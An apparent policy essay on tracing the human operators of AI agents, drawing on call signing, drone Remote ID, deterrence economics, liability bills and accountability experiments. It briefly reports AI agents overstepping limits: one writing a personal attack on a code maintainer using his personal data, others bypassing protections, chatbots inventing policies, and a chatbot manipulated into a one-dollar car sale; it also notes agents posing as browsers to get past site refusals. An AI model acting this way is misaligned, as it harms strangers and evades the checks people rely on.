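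Many websites already refuse agents, but they rely on the name the agent gives. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray sent requests to 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name the visitor gave (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Depending on the name, between 18% and 28% of sites refused a visitor that claimed to be a known AI agent or crawler, compared with 5.7% for an unfamiliar research bot and 0.5% for a visitor calling itself Firefox.

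The researchers then requested pages that had refused their imitation of Anthropic's page-fetching service through the real service, which uses network addresses the company has published, and obtained 77% of them. Most of these sites were evidently objecting to a claim they couldn't verify, not to Anthropic's agent. But 61% of the refusals the researchers' program received under AI names disappeared when it identified itself as Chrome. Refusing agents by name therefore puts small operators who are honest about running one at a disadvantage to those who lie.

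Signatures would remove part of this unfairness. Chen and colleagues argue that signatures would let any operator prove who they are without owning a block of network addresses. But a website's owner might still admit only signers they have heard of, which would favour the large platforms.

Honest people who want to stay anonymous would lose more. Someone who uses an agent to read about an illness, or about their employer's legal troubles, would have to go through a platform that knows who they are or publish a key of their own, which websites could recognise from one visit to the next. These users would lose less if sites let unsigned agents read and required a signature only for actions that can burden someone else, such as posting, buying or submitting code. That rule would have covered MJ Rathbun's code request, provided GitHub could tell that an agent was using what looked like an ordinary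 account.

### Signed phone calls

Fraudsters could easily fake the number on a recipient's screen to pose as banks or government offices. Since 2021, American phone companies have had to sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, with extra time for some smaller companies. The company that puts a call onto the network signs a record of the calling number and its own name, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The signature identifies a phone company, so anyone looking for the caller has to ask that company about its customer, much as a website would have to ask an agent platform about the person using an agent.

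The signing company also gives each call a grade, called an attestation level, based on how much it knows about the caller. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* reports figures for each level from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
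| B | It knows the customer but not their right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| No level reported | Nothing | 52.5% | about 3.5% |

The last row is calculated from the other rows and the overall robocall rate of 3.2%. By the same arithmetic, about 43% of robocalls arrived with an attestation, and about one in six had an A. Of the calls with any attestation, 2.9% were robocalls, only slightly less than the share among the rest. A signature was therefore a weak indicator of whether a call was a robocall, although the grade was a better one. But the company that assigns the grade also earns money from the call. The ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

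The signing rule's effect on the number of robocalls depends heavily on the starting year. ScamVerify, a commercial service that tracks scam numbers, gives totals of 58.5 billion for 2019 and 45.9 billion for 2020, and attributes the drop to the pandemic. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years after the rule took effect. That is fewer calls than in 2019 but more than in 2020. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so they are a rough measure of fraud.

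Robocall complaints to the FTC fell much more, from 3.43 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.10 million in 2024, before rising to 1.60 million in 2025. People may have received fewer harmful calls, their phones may have blocked more of them, or they may have stopped complaining. The FTC also ran its largest campaign against illegal telemarketing during the same period, so signatures alone can't explain the decline.

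Robocallers and the companies that served them got around STIR/SHAKEN, a call-signing scheme, through gaps that resemble those in agent identity. The scheme works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call loses its signature when it crosses older equipment. TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls between the largest carriers arrived signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% elsewhere. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion that some signers deliberately route calls over the older networks to hide their identity.

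Tracing a call takes work even when somebody has signed it. The phone industry's tracing consortium, the Industry Traceback Group (2025), asks each company in turn where it got the call, and in 2024 the average trace passed through 4.9 steps. About 70% of traces identified a signing company in the call's path. In about 7% of completed traces, a phone company reported that someone had broken into its customer's system or account to make the calls, which is similar to using a stolen key. Other companies impersonated legitimate carriers, and 77 companies ignored at least three requests for information.

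TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that traces that year found 30 or more previously unseen phone companies a month. Some filings in the official register of carriers used stolen company identities. About 75 traces involved calls with both a faked number and an A-level attestation.

Enforcement made the signatures more effective. When a trace is complete, the company that let the call onto the network can warn or drop its customer. Companies did so in 69% of cases in 2024, down from 84% the year before. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, can also act against these companies. Carriers may accept calls only from companies with a filing in the FCC's register, so losing that filing puts a company out of business. STI-GA (2026), the body that sets the rules for signing certificates, reports that FCC enforcement and other orders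 caused many companies to lose or gain their authorisation to sign in 2025.

Robocalls then fell to 48.7 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). The timing suggests that removing companies helped. But the share of calls that arrived signed also rose, from 38.0% in September 2025 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*) to 54.8% the following August, and these figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

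The FCC evidently doesn't think signing calls is enough. Its May 2026 proposals, in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, would make each phone company investigate the companies that send it calls and cut off likely sources of illegal ones. They would also turn the attestation levels into binding rules and prohibit companies from assigning levels they can't justify.

The closest equivalent for agents would be to hold a platform responsible for the customers whose requests it signs, with exclusion as the penalty. The phone figures suggest that without such a penalty, some platforms would sign for anyone who paid. The figures are weaker evidence about careless operators. Robocallers intend to make the calls and will spend money to avoid being found, whereas someone who neglects an agent has little reason to buy a false identity. Signing might change a careless operator's behaviour more than it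 changed the robocallers', but the phone scheme can't show whether it would.

### Drones that broadcast an identity

Remote ID applies to individuals more directly. Most drones that American owners must register have to broadcast an identifying code, their position, and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the name linked to the code in its records. Remote ID is therefore a form of identity escrow, like the Chinese system for agents.

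Drone pilots were supposed to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule by September 2023, but the agency held off enforcement until March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters for older drones were scarce. Compliance is also hard to measure. A receiver can't count drones that broadcast nothing, so investigators need radar or another way to detect them. Counting signatures to estimate what share of AI agents sign has the same problem, because the count misses agents that don't sign.

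Pilots had already made their drones traceable through Remote ID when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2024 that state and local police knew little about the system or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was developing a way for officers to look up registration details, but had no plan or timetable for releasing it.

Agent identity could easily fail in the same way. Operators might register and platforms might sign, but the people who receive complaints wouldn't know whom to ask for a name. It would also be harder to use than a drone's signal, which can lead an officer to the pilot while the drone is still in the air. An agent's signature gives no location, and its operator may be asleep or in another country. The auditors' findings cover whether police could use the drone system, not whether pilots flew more carefully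 because of it.

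## When a traced operator has enough to lose

A complaint that reaches the right operator changes their behaviour only if they stand to lose something from it. Gary Becker set out the standard economic model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), in which a person decides whether to offend by comparing the gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Later economists applied the same reasoning to accidents, where the choice is how much precaution to take. Running an agent usually resembles the accident case, since most operators don't want to hurt anyone but would rather not read everything the agent writes.

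### The cost of care and the cost of being caught

An operator who makes this calculation will supervise the agent if

C < (h₀ − h₁) × d × a × S

- C is the monthly cost of supervision.
- h₀ is the chance that the agent harms someone in a given month without supervision, and h₁ is the chance with it.
- d is the chance that somebody notices the harm and pursues it.
- a is the chance that the trail then reaches the operator.
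- S is the loss that the operator suffers as a result, in money or in anything else they value.

The right-hand side is the average monthly loss that the operator avoids through supervision. Attribution raises only a. Because the terms multiply, even perfect attribution has little effect if d or S is close to zero.

Three invented operators could each supervise their agent for $60 a month, perhaps two hours of reading drafts. Supervision would cut the monthly chance of harm from 30% to 5%, so h₀ − h₁ = 0.25. An identity system raises the chance that harm is traced to the operator from 10% (a = 0.1) to 100% (a = 1).

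| Operator | d | S | Loss saved at a = 0.1 | Loss saved at a = 1 | Effect of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist whose agent sends code to volunteer projects | 0.02 | $2,000 | $1 | $10 | None: supervising still costs more than it saves |
| Freelancer whose agent emails strangers to find work | 0.3 | $2,000 | $15 | $150 | The freelancer starts to supervise |
| Company whose agent deals with suppliers | 0.3 | $50,000 | $375 | $3,750 | None: the company supervised already |

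Tracing multiplies the expected loss by ten in every row, but it changes only the freelancer's decision. The freelancer's break-even point is a = 0.4, so tracing a third of harms would not make the freelancer supervise, but tracing half would. Even with perfect tracing, supervision would be worthwhile for the hobbyist only if S exceeded $12,000. The company would supervise even if only one in sixty of its harms were traced to it.

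The result for the company depends on treating supervision as all or nothing. Suppose a second, stricter check cost $500 a month and cut the chance of harm by another five percentage points. It would save the company $75 a month at a = 0.1 and $750 at a = 1, so tracing would make an already fairly careful operator more careful.

In the formula, doubling a has the same effect as doubling S. Becker remarked that people with experience of the courts generally thought a higher chance of conviction deterred more than a harsher sentence. If operators react the same way, tracing would have a somewhat larger effect than these figures imply. But the formula also assumes that operators know the risk their agent poses and can lose the whole of S. Many operators misjudge that risk, and a judgment-proof operator, who has too few assets to pay for the harm, cannot lose the whole of S.

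### Small harms spread over many people

A d as low as the hobbyist's 0.02 may be realistic for much of the harm that agents do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell gave several reasons why someone who causes harm may never be sued. The harm may be spread so widely that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue, it may appear only years later, or nobody may be able to tell who caused it. An identity system deals with the last problem but does little about widely spread harm.

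Suppose the hobbyist's agent sends unusable code to 200 projects in a month, and each submission wastes 20 minutes of a volunteer's time. If that time is worth $60 an hour, each volunteer loses $20 and together they lose $4,000, more than sixty times what supervision would have cost. But if making a complaint takes an hour, each volunteer would spend $60 worth of time over a $20 loss. Most of them would just close the submission, even if it carried the operator's full name.

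Angry people sometimes pursue a grievance at a loss, and Shambaugh spent far more time on MJ Rathbun than any compensation would have justified. But he was responding to a personal attack. Matplotlib's maintainers dealt with the earlier stream of poor contributions by changing their rules, which protected the project but had very little effect on the people behind the agents.

Tracing could raise d indirectly if a platform used it to add up small complaints. GitHub might give maintainers a button for reporting a bad submission, and with a stable identifier it could see that 200 reports from 200 projects all concerned the same operator. If this raised the hobbyist's d from 0.02 to 0.3, the hobbyist would be in the freelancer's position, where supervision saves $150 a month with perfect tracing. The button alone would not be enough, because at a = 0.1 supervision saves only $15. GitHub would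 not need a legal name, as long as it could tell that the agents had the same owner and could keep that owner from returning with a new account.

For harms that escape lawsuits, Shavell proposed regulation, meaning rules that people must follow before any harm occurs. A rule could require every operator to limit how many strangers an agent contacts in a day, and a platform could enforce the limit automatically without waiting for a complaint. He pointed out that regulation works badly when the regulator knows less about the risks than the people running the activity. A sensible daily limit is easy to set, but a general rule on how closely to read an agent's messages would be much harder to write because the right amount of reading varies widely with the task.

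### Blaming the wrong operator

A mistaken trace may let the responsible operator go free, and it may also lead to a penalty for an innocent person. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how such mistakes affect the deterrence of attacks between states. In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an unreliable signal about whether an attack took place and who carried it out, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

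The defender can perceive an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for break-ins on military networks, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, an attacker holds back only if attacking would raise its chance of suffering retaliation by enough to outweigh the benefit. A state that expects retaliation whatever it does has little to gain from restraint. The same reasoning applies to agents. Let w be the chance that an operator suffers the penalty S in a month when their agent has harmed nobody. The condition for supervising then becomes

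C < (h₀ − h₁) × (d × a − w) × S

With perfect tracing, supervision saves the freelancer $150 a month if there is no chance of wrongful blame (w) and $140 if w is 2%. The saving falls below the $60 cost of supervision only when w passes 18%, which would be an extraordinary rate of error. So occasional wrongful blame would be unfair to the freelancer but would do little to make them careless. But a 2% chance of wrongful blame completely cancels the hobbyist's incentive, because the hobbyist's d × a is only 0.02.

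Baliga and his co-authors' main finding is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and the others less, so the others have less to fear and attack more often as well. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean network addresses in its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already a prime suspect. An agent service with many spammers among its customers could provide similar cover. Recipients would tend to blame it for any unsigned spam, so operators elsewhere could send spam at less risk.

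When the model allows one attacker to imitate another, the states most likely to be imitated are aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. This is a problem for identity systems, because a stolen signing key is most useful to a thief when everyone trusts that its signatures identify the owner.

Better attribution strengthens deterrence in some cases and weakens it in others. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms helps, and that missing an attack is better than blaming the wrong party. But deterrence can suffer if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or demands too much certainty.

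A more accurate trail won't automatically make operators more careful, and an invented example shows how it can backfire. A platform bans an operator whenever it is at least 75% sure that the operator's agent caused the harm. Its records make it 80% sure in every case, so it always bans the suspect. It then buys a better forensic tool, which makes it 95% sure in some cases and only 60% sure in the rest, so it now bans suspects only in the 95% cases. Far fewer innocent people lose their accounts, but about a third of the guilty operators it would previously have banned keep theirs. That may well be an acceptable trade, since wrongful bans are a harm in themselves.

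Baliga and his co-authors also find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should be toughest on the attackers who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to the threat of retaliation. For AI agents, that would mean being strictest with operators who have signed and registered. But unlike the states in the model, operators can opt out by no longer signing if it brings them mainly trouble. The advice therefore suits a compulsory scheme much better than a voluntary one.

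### Penalties that a name makes possible

*Blocking* is the easiest penalty to impose and usually the quickest. A platform can close an account without going to court and on weaker evidence than a judge would accept, which raises both d and the risk of punishing the wrong person. The operator's loss depends on what the account was worth to them. MJ Rathbun's account was new and disposable, so its operator would have lost almost nothing. A freelance programmer who had to register agents under the account that holds ten years of their work would have much more to lose.

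The same applies to companies that need access to a network to do business. An agent provider that depended on the guaranteed access in Senator Warner's bill would probably fear losing its registration more than an ordinary fine.

Unlike blocking, damages compensate the victim. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his journey, and the airline refused his claim. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote, and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

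Moffatt could use a low-cost tribunal, and he had bought a ticket from the company he was suing. A stranger defamed by an agent would have neither advantage. They might have to spend many thousands of dollars on a lawsuit they could lose, against an individual who might be unable to pay. The threat of damages is therefore weak for many of the harms that individual operators' agents cause.

*Fines* don't depend on whether a victim can afford to sue. The UK's data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the formula, a large enough fine makes up for rare enforcement. A $1 million fine would make supervision worthwhile for any of the three operators even if the authorities pursued only one harm in 4,000, provided the trail still led to the operator and the operator could pay. But regulators are unlikely to impose such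 a fine over a few thousand dollars' worth of wasted volunteer time.

They also need a rule that covers the agent and staff who can enforce it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and that many agents fall outside that class. The EU has also delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The paper argues that agents complicate the division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that enforcement requires. An operator in Europe may therefore be easy to identify and still have little reason to expect a regulator to act.

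Bad publicity can cost a company more than a court judgment would. In April 2025, the customer service chatbot at Cursor, a coding tool company, invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device. Many customers cancelled. According to Haykel, the chief executive apologised, refunded customers and promised to label replies written by AI. A Chevrolet dealership switched off its chatbot after people publicised that they had got it to agree to sell a $70,000 car for a dollar.

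Everyone knew from the beginning which companies ran these chatbots, so the prospect of blame was not enough to prevent the mistakes, although the companies reacted quickly once the stories spread. Cursor's unhappy users were paying customers who could punish the company by cancelling their subscriptions, which volunteers who receive an agent's bad code cannot do to its operator.

### Naming employers that broke safety rules

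The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety rather than AI. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a small fraction of workplaces. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers fined above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Two regions had done so since 2002. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the publicity's effect.

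An employer fined $41,000 probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but where the cutoff was $40,000, OSHA issued a press release only about the first. Johnson compared what happened around employers just above the cutoff with what happened around those just below it. OSHA had inspected and fined both groups, so the comparison separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. OSHA had not publicly announced the policy, according to slides from Johnson (2022), so employers had little reason to bargain their fines down to just below the cutoff.

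His main results concern other nearby workplaces in the same industry, whose managers had probably seen the news. Those within five kilometres of the named employer had 73% fewer violations. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports reductions of about 36% within ten kilometres and about 30% within fifty. For comparison, other research had found that an ordinary OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

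Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release did. He told Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that the figure depends on assumptions, and he started from about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles after a release. A rough check gives a similar answer, since improving 311 workplaces by 30% removes about as many violations as improving 194 of them by 48%.

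OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, so a press release might appear to improve compliance if it changed which workplaces the agency visited. Johnson's appendix addresses this problem formally. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, the releases also led to fewer injuries and deaths, which suggests that the workplaces actually became safer.

A press release may have frightened nearby employers or simply reminded them that OSHA was active in the area. Fear of the consequences fits the regional pattern better, because employers improved only where unions were strong, and a reminder should have worked where they were weak too. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers make costly demands and unions help them press those demands. Customers can apply similar pressure. According to Duke's account, a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week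 after OSHA publicised its violations. A former head of OSHA also recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

The study supports one part of the case for naming operators. OSHA knew who all these employers were, so a was already 1, and publishing some of the names gave other employers more to lose. A company that runs agents and depends on its staff, its customers or other businesses would probably respond similarly. A hobbyist with no colleagues who care about the agent is more like an employer in a region with weak unions, where publicity had no effect.

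The results also depend on how OSHA chose the names. It inspected each workplace and imposed a fine before it told the newspapers, so readers had good reason to believe the accusation. An angry crowd that works out who runs an agent hasn't checked the accusation this way. If an identity system keeps names in escrow, the authority could follow OSHA's example and publish an operator's name only after establishing serious harm. This would restore much of the fear of publicity that escrow removes, without exposing operators who had done nothing wrong.

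### Laws on who answers for an agent

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a traced operator from arguing in a civil case that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with others. For example, if Shambaugh could find MJ Rathbun's operator and sue them in California, the operator could still argue that nobody would have expected a rejected piece of code to lead to a personal attack.

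Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, so that operators and developers of agents could face criminal and civil liability. The bill covers break-ins and damage to computers, so it would not cover an agent that publishes an insulting article or wastes a maintainer's time.

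The bill sets different liability tests for developers and operators, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the operator's test more simply as liability for reckless deployment.

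If liability depends on what the operator actually knew, an operator who never reads the agent's logs is harder to convict than one who reads them and sees a warning. The law would then give operators a reason not to read them. A test based on what a reasonable operator should have known would avoid this, because ignorance would not protect the operator.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. He thought existing civil law was more adaptable and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for the harm even if they had been careful.

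Supervision also saves an operator more under a negligence rule than under strict liability. The formula above describes strict liability, because the operator pays whenever a harm is traced to them, and supervision only makes the harm less likely. Under a negligence rule, an operator who has supervised properly owes nothing, so supervision saves h₀ × d × a × S. For the freelancer with perfect tracing, that is $180 a month instead of $150. The advantage disappears if the court can't tell whether the operator supervised, which the usual identity records don't show. Operators would need to keep their own evidence, such as a log of which messages they approved.

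Much of the political attention is on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Tracing adds little to such proposals because the developers of the leading models are large, well-known companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, California knew whom to sue (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). Holding developers liable could give the victims of an anonymous operator somebody to sue. It would do less to make the operator careful unless developers passed the pressure on, for instance by closing the accounts of customers whose agents cause trouble.

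The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds that existing law already applies. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about agents that had bypassed protections or reached outside systems. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these were enquiries rather than penalties and that the ICO had not found anybody in breach.

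Data protection law could cover some harms that the hacking bill would not, such as MJ Rathbun's use of personal information about Shambaugh. In British law, the main duties fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. British law exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that the equivalent European exemption did not cover publishing information about people on an open website. A hobbyist whose agent writes about a named stranger might therefore count as a controller.

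The definition fits such cases poorly, however, because the operator may have decided only that the agent should write a blog, while the agent chose the person and looked up the information. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO has asked for evidence by 20 November on who counts as the controller of an agent. The ICO will use the answers in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

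## Whether people check more when they must answer for the result

People take more care when they expect to explain their decisions to somebody, even if they don't face a fine, ban or lawsuit. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability", and in their experiments it usually carries no fine. If the expectation alone is enough, a name on an agent's credential could influence even the hobbyist in the deterrence formula, whom no realistic penalty would persuade to supervise.

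### When having to explain improves judgment

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce errors of judgment, increase them or make no difference, depending on who wants the explanation and when. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, asks how people reached the decision rather than only how it turned out, knows something about the subject and has a legitimate reason to ask.

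People who know what their listeners think can simply agree with them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that simulated a meeting about an advertisement, staff from several advertising agencies took the easier option of agreeing. Managers who had to answer for their choices sometimes favoured information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other bad effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

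A name on an agent's request meets the condition about timing. The operator knows from registration that others can trace the agent, before writing its instructions or deciding how closely to watch it. It is less clear whether operators know their audience's views. An operator can't tell whether a complaint will come from a maintainer, a customer or a judge, and that uncertainty should make them more careful. But some operators care mainly about an audience they know well. If an operator's friends enjoy watching agents misbehave, putting the operator's name on the agent might encourage a bolder experiment.

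Knowing the operator's name does not lead people to ask how the operator supervised the agent. Someone who receives a bad message complains about the message, but rarely asks what permissions the operator gave the agent or how often the operator read its logs, and usually has no way to check the answer. A court would ask, but few small harms reach a court. A platform could easily ask operators at registration how they intend to supervise the agent, and tell them that it will ask to see the records if anyone complains.

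### Catching a machine's mistakes

Operators also have to review work that is usually right, which makes it easy to stop checking. Researchers call the resulting errors automation bias. People miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an omission error), or follow the machine's advice when better evidence contradicts it (a commission error).

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of how common these errors are. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted,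 and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, believing it was about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid can't explain why they failed to check. The aid still improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the most encouraging result for identity proposals, but it depends on what people think they will have to answer for. An employee who answers to a manager for the number of customer requests their agent closes has a reason to check that number, but much less reason to check whether the agent was rude to a stranger.

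Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots flying simulated flights that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious in general. Pilots also answer for their flights every working day, so the researchers' demand may have added little. An identity system imposes accountability from outside, as the researchers did, and cannot select for operators who already feel accountable.

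Two smaller experiments found that accountability made a difference. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but only among students who were not accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested people without a researcher in the room, which is closer to how somebody runs an agent at home. Forty people managed resources alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the scores of both player and partner. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou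 and Wilkins, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that the people who expected to justify themselves shared more. Telling the other group that nobody was collecting data probably enlarged the difference, but an anonymous operator is in much the same position. Neither group had to keep up its behaviour for weeks, as an operator would, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

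*Check the box!* (2023) reports less encouraging results from a task that resembles modern office work. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, played recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and one group's instructions described it as using artificial intelligence. For each job, the researchers planted three mistakes in the ratings, which participants could find only by opening an applicant's details. One group received basic instructions. Another also learned that the system could make errors. A third learned that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

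| Group | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of five, first job |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Told they were responsible and must explain | 10.5 | 4.16 |
| Told that the system makes errors | 15.2 | 4.39 |

The people who had to explain themselves said they felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. They knew about the requirement before deciding, and it concerned their reasoning, so the experiment met two of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. With about thirty people in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants in every group may also have expected the researchers to judge them. The warning about errors, however, led people to open nearly twice as many detail pages as the basic instructions did. An operator who gets a specific warning about how agents go wrong may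 therefore check more than one who only knows that the agent's actions can be traced to them. The extra checking did not significantly improve people's choices, though most groups were already close to a perfect score because the task was easy.

### What people do when others can see their use of AI

No one seems to have directly repeated the Skitka, Mosier and Burdick experiment with current AI agents. The closest recent work is on what happens when an employer can see how much a worker relies on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide which 30% of them could return for the same job at double the pay. In the control group, the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy. In another group, the evaluator also saw how often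 the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see the switch and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. When the evaluator could see switches, workers spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no better. They became no better at telling when the AI was right, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They knew the evaluator had instructions to consider only expected accuracy. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had good records, and telling the workers so, did not help.

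Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later had some of the workers rate one another, they penalised a colleague slightly more for accepting three additional AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. The effect also appeared in a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), where the impression participants made did not affect their pay. In rounds where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, AI use fell by 6.9 percentage points from 79%.

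Identity proposals depend on people changing their behavior when they are observed, and Almog's workers did. But they tried to look independent, which made their work worse. Operators whose names appear on an agent's output might likewise focus on looking good, by polishing the text or removing signs that an agent wrote it, without changing the agent's permissions. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes similar behavior in a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Employees who had to defend AI output rarely passed it on unchanged. They reinterpreted it, reshaped it and sometimes hid it to protect their credibility, depending on whom they had to convince.

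The image task also differs from supervising an agent because the AI's advice was usually worth taking and checking it harder had little value. If an agent often makes harmful mistakes, some extra reluctance to accept its work would be useful, but only if operators applied it to the agent's actions, including those nobody expects to be asked about.

### Moving the blame to a delegate

Someone who hands over a decision may also expect to answer for it less. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to divide, worth three Swiss francs each. Player A could choose a fair division, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave A and B nine each and the two receivers one each. In the main version, A could also hand the choice to B, who earned the same as A from either division. One receiver could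 then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

The receivers stated their punishments in advance for every possible case. In the main version, and in another version where A could delegate to a computerised die, they took these average amounts when the division turned out to be unfair:

| Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, directly | 4.27 | 0.75 |
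| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, directly (version with the die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person removed about 69% of A's punishment, which made delegation profitable. When A delegated, B chose the unfair division 40% of the time. After the average punishment, A earned 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) ≈ 5.9 points by delegating, compared with about 4.8 by choosing the fair division directly and 4.7 by choosing the unfair one. If the receivers had also taken the full 4.27 points from A when B chose unfairly, A would have earned only about 4.7 points by delegating, so the whole advantage of delegating came from the shift in blame.

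The players understood this. Only 17% of A players delegated when punishment was impossible, compared with 56% when it was possible. When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play ten rounds with changing partners, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the receivers did not learn to blame the delegators more.

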